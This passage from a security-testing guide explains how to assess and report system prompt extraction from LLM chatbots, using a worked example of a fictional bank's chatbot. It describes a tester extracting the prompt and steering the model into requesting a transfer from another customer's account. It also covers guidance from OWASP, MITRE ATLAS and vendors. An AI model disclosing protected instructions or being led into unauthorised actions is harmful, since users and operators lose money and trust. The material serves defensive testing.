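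3. Does it reveal a rule that nothing else enforces? The tester should try to break the rule and, if that works, report the missing check.
4. Did it enable an attack that the tester demonstrated? The tester should report the attack, with the extraction as one of its steps.
5. Does the client have a commercial reason to keep it secret? The tester should record this as a business risk, apart from the security severity.

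The tester should answer every question, even after answering yes to one, because the same prompt can both contain a key and reveal a missing check. If the text is genuine and the other four answers are no, the extraction is an informational finding.

The easiest question to get wrong is whether the extracted prompt made a demonstrated attack possible, because a tester who extracts a prompt and then breaks into something will naturally think one led to the other. The tester can't forget the prompt, so a colleague who hasn't seen it should try the attack. If the colleague succeeds about as quickly, the extraction wasn't necessary, and the report should say that the attack works without it.

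Suppose Larkfield Bank's tester has two test accounts with $10,000 in each. The tester extracts nearly the same prompt in five new conversations, and the bank confirms all but one word of the text. The prompt contains no secret, because the bank prints the $5,000 limit in its brochures.

The tester then tries both of the prompt's restrictions. They send $3,000 in the morning and another $3,000 from a new conversation in the afternoon. The balance of the first test account falls to $4,000, so the server isn't enforcing the daily limit. While still logged in to that account, the tester gets the model to request a transfer out of the second test account. The server rejects the request because the account belongs to someone else, so the ownership check works.

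A colleague who hasn't read the prompt makes the same two $3,000 transfers after reading a brochure. The bank also sees no commercial value in the prompt's instructions. The assessment's security finding is therefore about the payment server, not the extracted prompt.

### The finding written badly and well

Testers could report the same afternoon's work in very different ways.

| | Poor version | Sound version |
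|---|---|---|
| Title | System prompt leakage | Payment server doesn't enforce the daily transfer limit |
| Severity | High (7.5) | Medium (6.5) |
| Evidence | A screenshot of the prompt | Two transfers totalling $6,000 in one day, with the account balance before and after |
| Harm | "Attackers could use this information to bypass security controls" | A thief with a stolen login can take everything in the account in a day, not just $5,000 |
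| Fix | Tell the model never to reveal its instructions, and block replies that contain them | Add up the day's transfers on the server and reject any that would take the total over $5,000 |
| Retest | Ask for the prompt again | Repeat the two transfers |

The poor version's score of 7.5 is too high even if extracting the prompt counts as a loss of confidentiality. It would be correct if anyone could use the chatbot, but only customers with a login can, so a loss of confidentiality alone can score at most 6.5. The sound version also scores 6.5, but it records no loss of confidentiality and a high loss of integrity, because customers rely on the limit to cap what a thief can take. A tester who considered the loss of integrity low would score it 4.3, which is also Medium.

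The recommended fix matters more than the severity score. Invicti offers a sample instruction telling the model never to disclose, repeat or paraphrase its instructions, but this defence made little difference in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Invicti's other recommendations, filtering replies and keeping sensitive configuration out of the prompt, are better. Acunetix's only recommendation is to remove or disguise sensitive prompt text before users see it.

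If Larkfield follows the poor version, the model might refuse when the tester asks for the prompt again. The tester would then close the finding, even though customers could still send $6,000 a day.

If the server had rejected the second transfer, the tester would have had only the prompt to report. A suitable note would be:

> We rate this finding as informational. The chatbot discloses its instructions to customers. We obtained them in three messages, and the bank confirmed the text. They contain no credentials or customer data. In our tests, the payment server enforced the daily limit and checked who owned the account. No fix is needed, but developers should assume that customers can read anything they add to these instructions.

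If the prompt had also contained the database key, the title would be something like "Customer database key disclosed to chatbot users". The tester should then phone the bank before finishing the report, so that the bank can revoke the key.

### How reporting practice has changed

Guidance for testers has moved away from treating a leaked prompt as a finding in itself. The 2025 edition of OWASP's list includes an entry called "System Prompt Leakage", which testers can use as a ready-made title. HiddenLayer's 2024 report on Gemini, which used an invented passphrase, follows the older practice of treating the leak itself as the finding.

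Recent advice focuses on what the prompt contains. HackerDNA (2026), which runs hacking courses, calls extracting a system prompt "a fun demo" in its guide *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* and says the finding that matters is what the prompt reveals. Cobalt, a security testing firm, writes that the risks come from the leaked information, not the exposure itself. *System Prompt Extraction*, by SecureLayer7, another testing firm, calls a leaked prompt a map for attackers but advises clients to treat the prompt as semi-public and enforce their controls in code.

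The 2026 edition of OWASP's list makes it easier to report the underlying flaw under a category that describes the harm. According to Invicti, the new entry treats credentials in hidden text as sensitive information disclosure (number two on the list), so a tester who finds the database key can report it under that category. The entry also links leaked tool definitions to excessive agency (number three), the category for models with more functions or permissions than they need.

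OWASP (2025) published the first version of its AI Testing Guide, an open standard for testing AI systems, in November 2025. The guide has separate tests for prompt injection, injection through material the model reads, and leaks of sensitive data. Separate tests help testers avoid counting the method of attack, the disclosed text and the resulting harm as one flaw.

Testers who present extraction as a step in an attack can use terms from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. Its entry *Extract LLM System Prompt* covers obtaining the prompt through prompt injection or from a configuration file, and describes how the prompt can be valuable intellectual property. *Discover LLM System Information* covers reconnaissance, including looking for the full prompt, special characters that mean something to the model, and keywords that show which functions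 are available. All of these can help an attacker write malicious prompts. A narrower entry, *System Prompt*, adds bypassing guardrails as a motive.

ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so an entry in it doesn't establish that a product has a vulnerability. For example, it lists searching a victim's own website, which testers wouldn't report as a flaw in the website. A tester can cite an ATLAS entry to describe a step in an attack, but not to justify a severity rating.

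Unit 42 describes extraction as one step in its attack on Amazon's sample application, and CodeWall's report on McKinsey treats access to the prompts as part of the harm from another flaw.

The change is far from complete. Mindgard still compares prompts to credentials, and scanners still raise alerts titled "system prompt leakage". *Module 7*, training material from the networking and security company F5, teaches the 2025 category and compares disclosure to a leak of sensitive source code.

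It is also unclear how much the guidance has changed what testers write. Most clients keep their assessment reports confidential. Bounty platforms generally publish a report only if the company agrees, and a company has little reason to publish one it rejected as harmless. The public record is therefore mostly guides, product documentation and research meant to attract attention, much of it from companies that sell security services. A large testing firm could settle the question by counting how often its reports since 2023 listed an extracted prompt as a separate finding, and at what severity.

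### Why record a harmless extraction

If an extracted prompt does no harm, the tester can still include it in the report as an informational note. Leaving it out would shorten the report and give clients who track every item less to do, but a note takes only a few lines and can be useful for several reasons.

Testers can use an extracted prompt to decide what to test next. HackerDNA advises them to obtain the tool definitions early and then check which account each tool uses. If a tool only needs to read records but connects with an account that can also change them, the tester has a finding without having attacked anything. At Larkfield, the definition of send_transfer led the tester to try someone else's account. The report has to include that definition for readers to understand the choice and for later testers to repeat it.

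If the client told the model to keep its prompt private, the extraction also shows that this kind of instruction can fail. The client should then check whether anything important depends on another instruction, such as a rule about who may see which records. The model may still follow other rules reliably even though it gave away its prompt.

Recording the extraction also lets the client test whether its monitoring detects the kind of probing that Meiri recommends watching for. If the report gives the time of each message, Larkfield can check whether its logs or alerts would have revealed the attempt. A missed alert isn't serious for a leak this harmless, but the bank would want to know about it before someone probes for something valuable.

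Finally, prompts change, and a developer at Larkfield might add a fraud threshold or a map key next spring, believing that customers can't see it. The tester's note alone won't prevent this, but the bank can turn it into a rule for its developers and have software search each new version of the prompt for keys before release.
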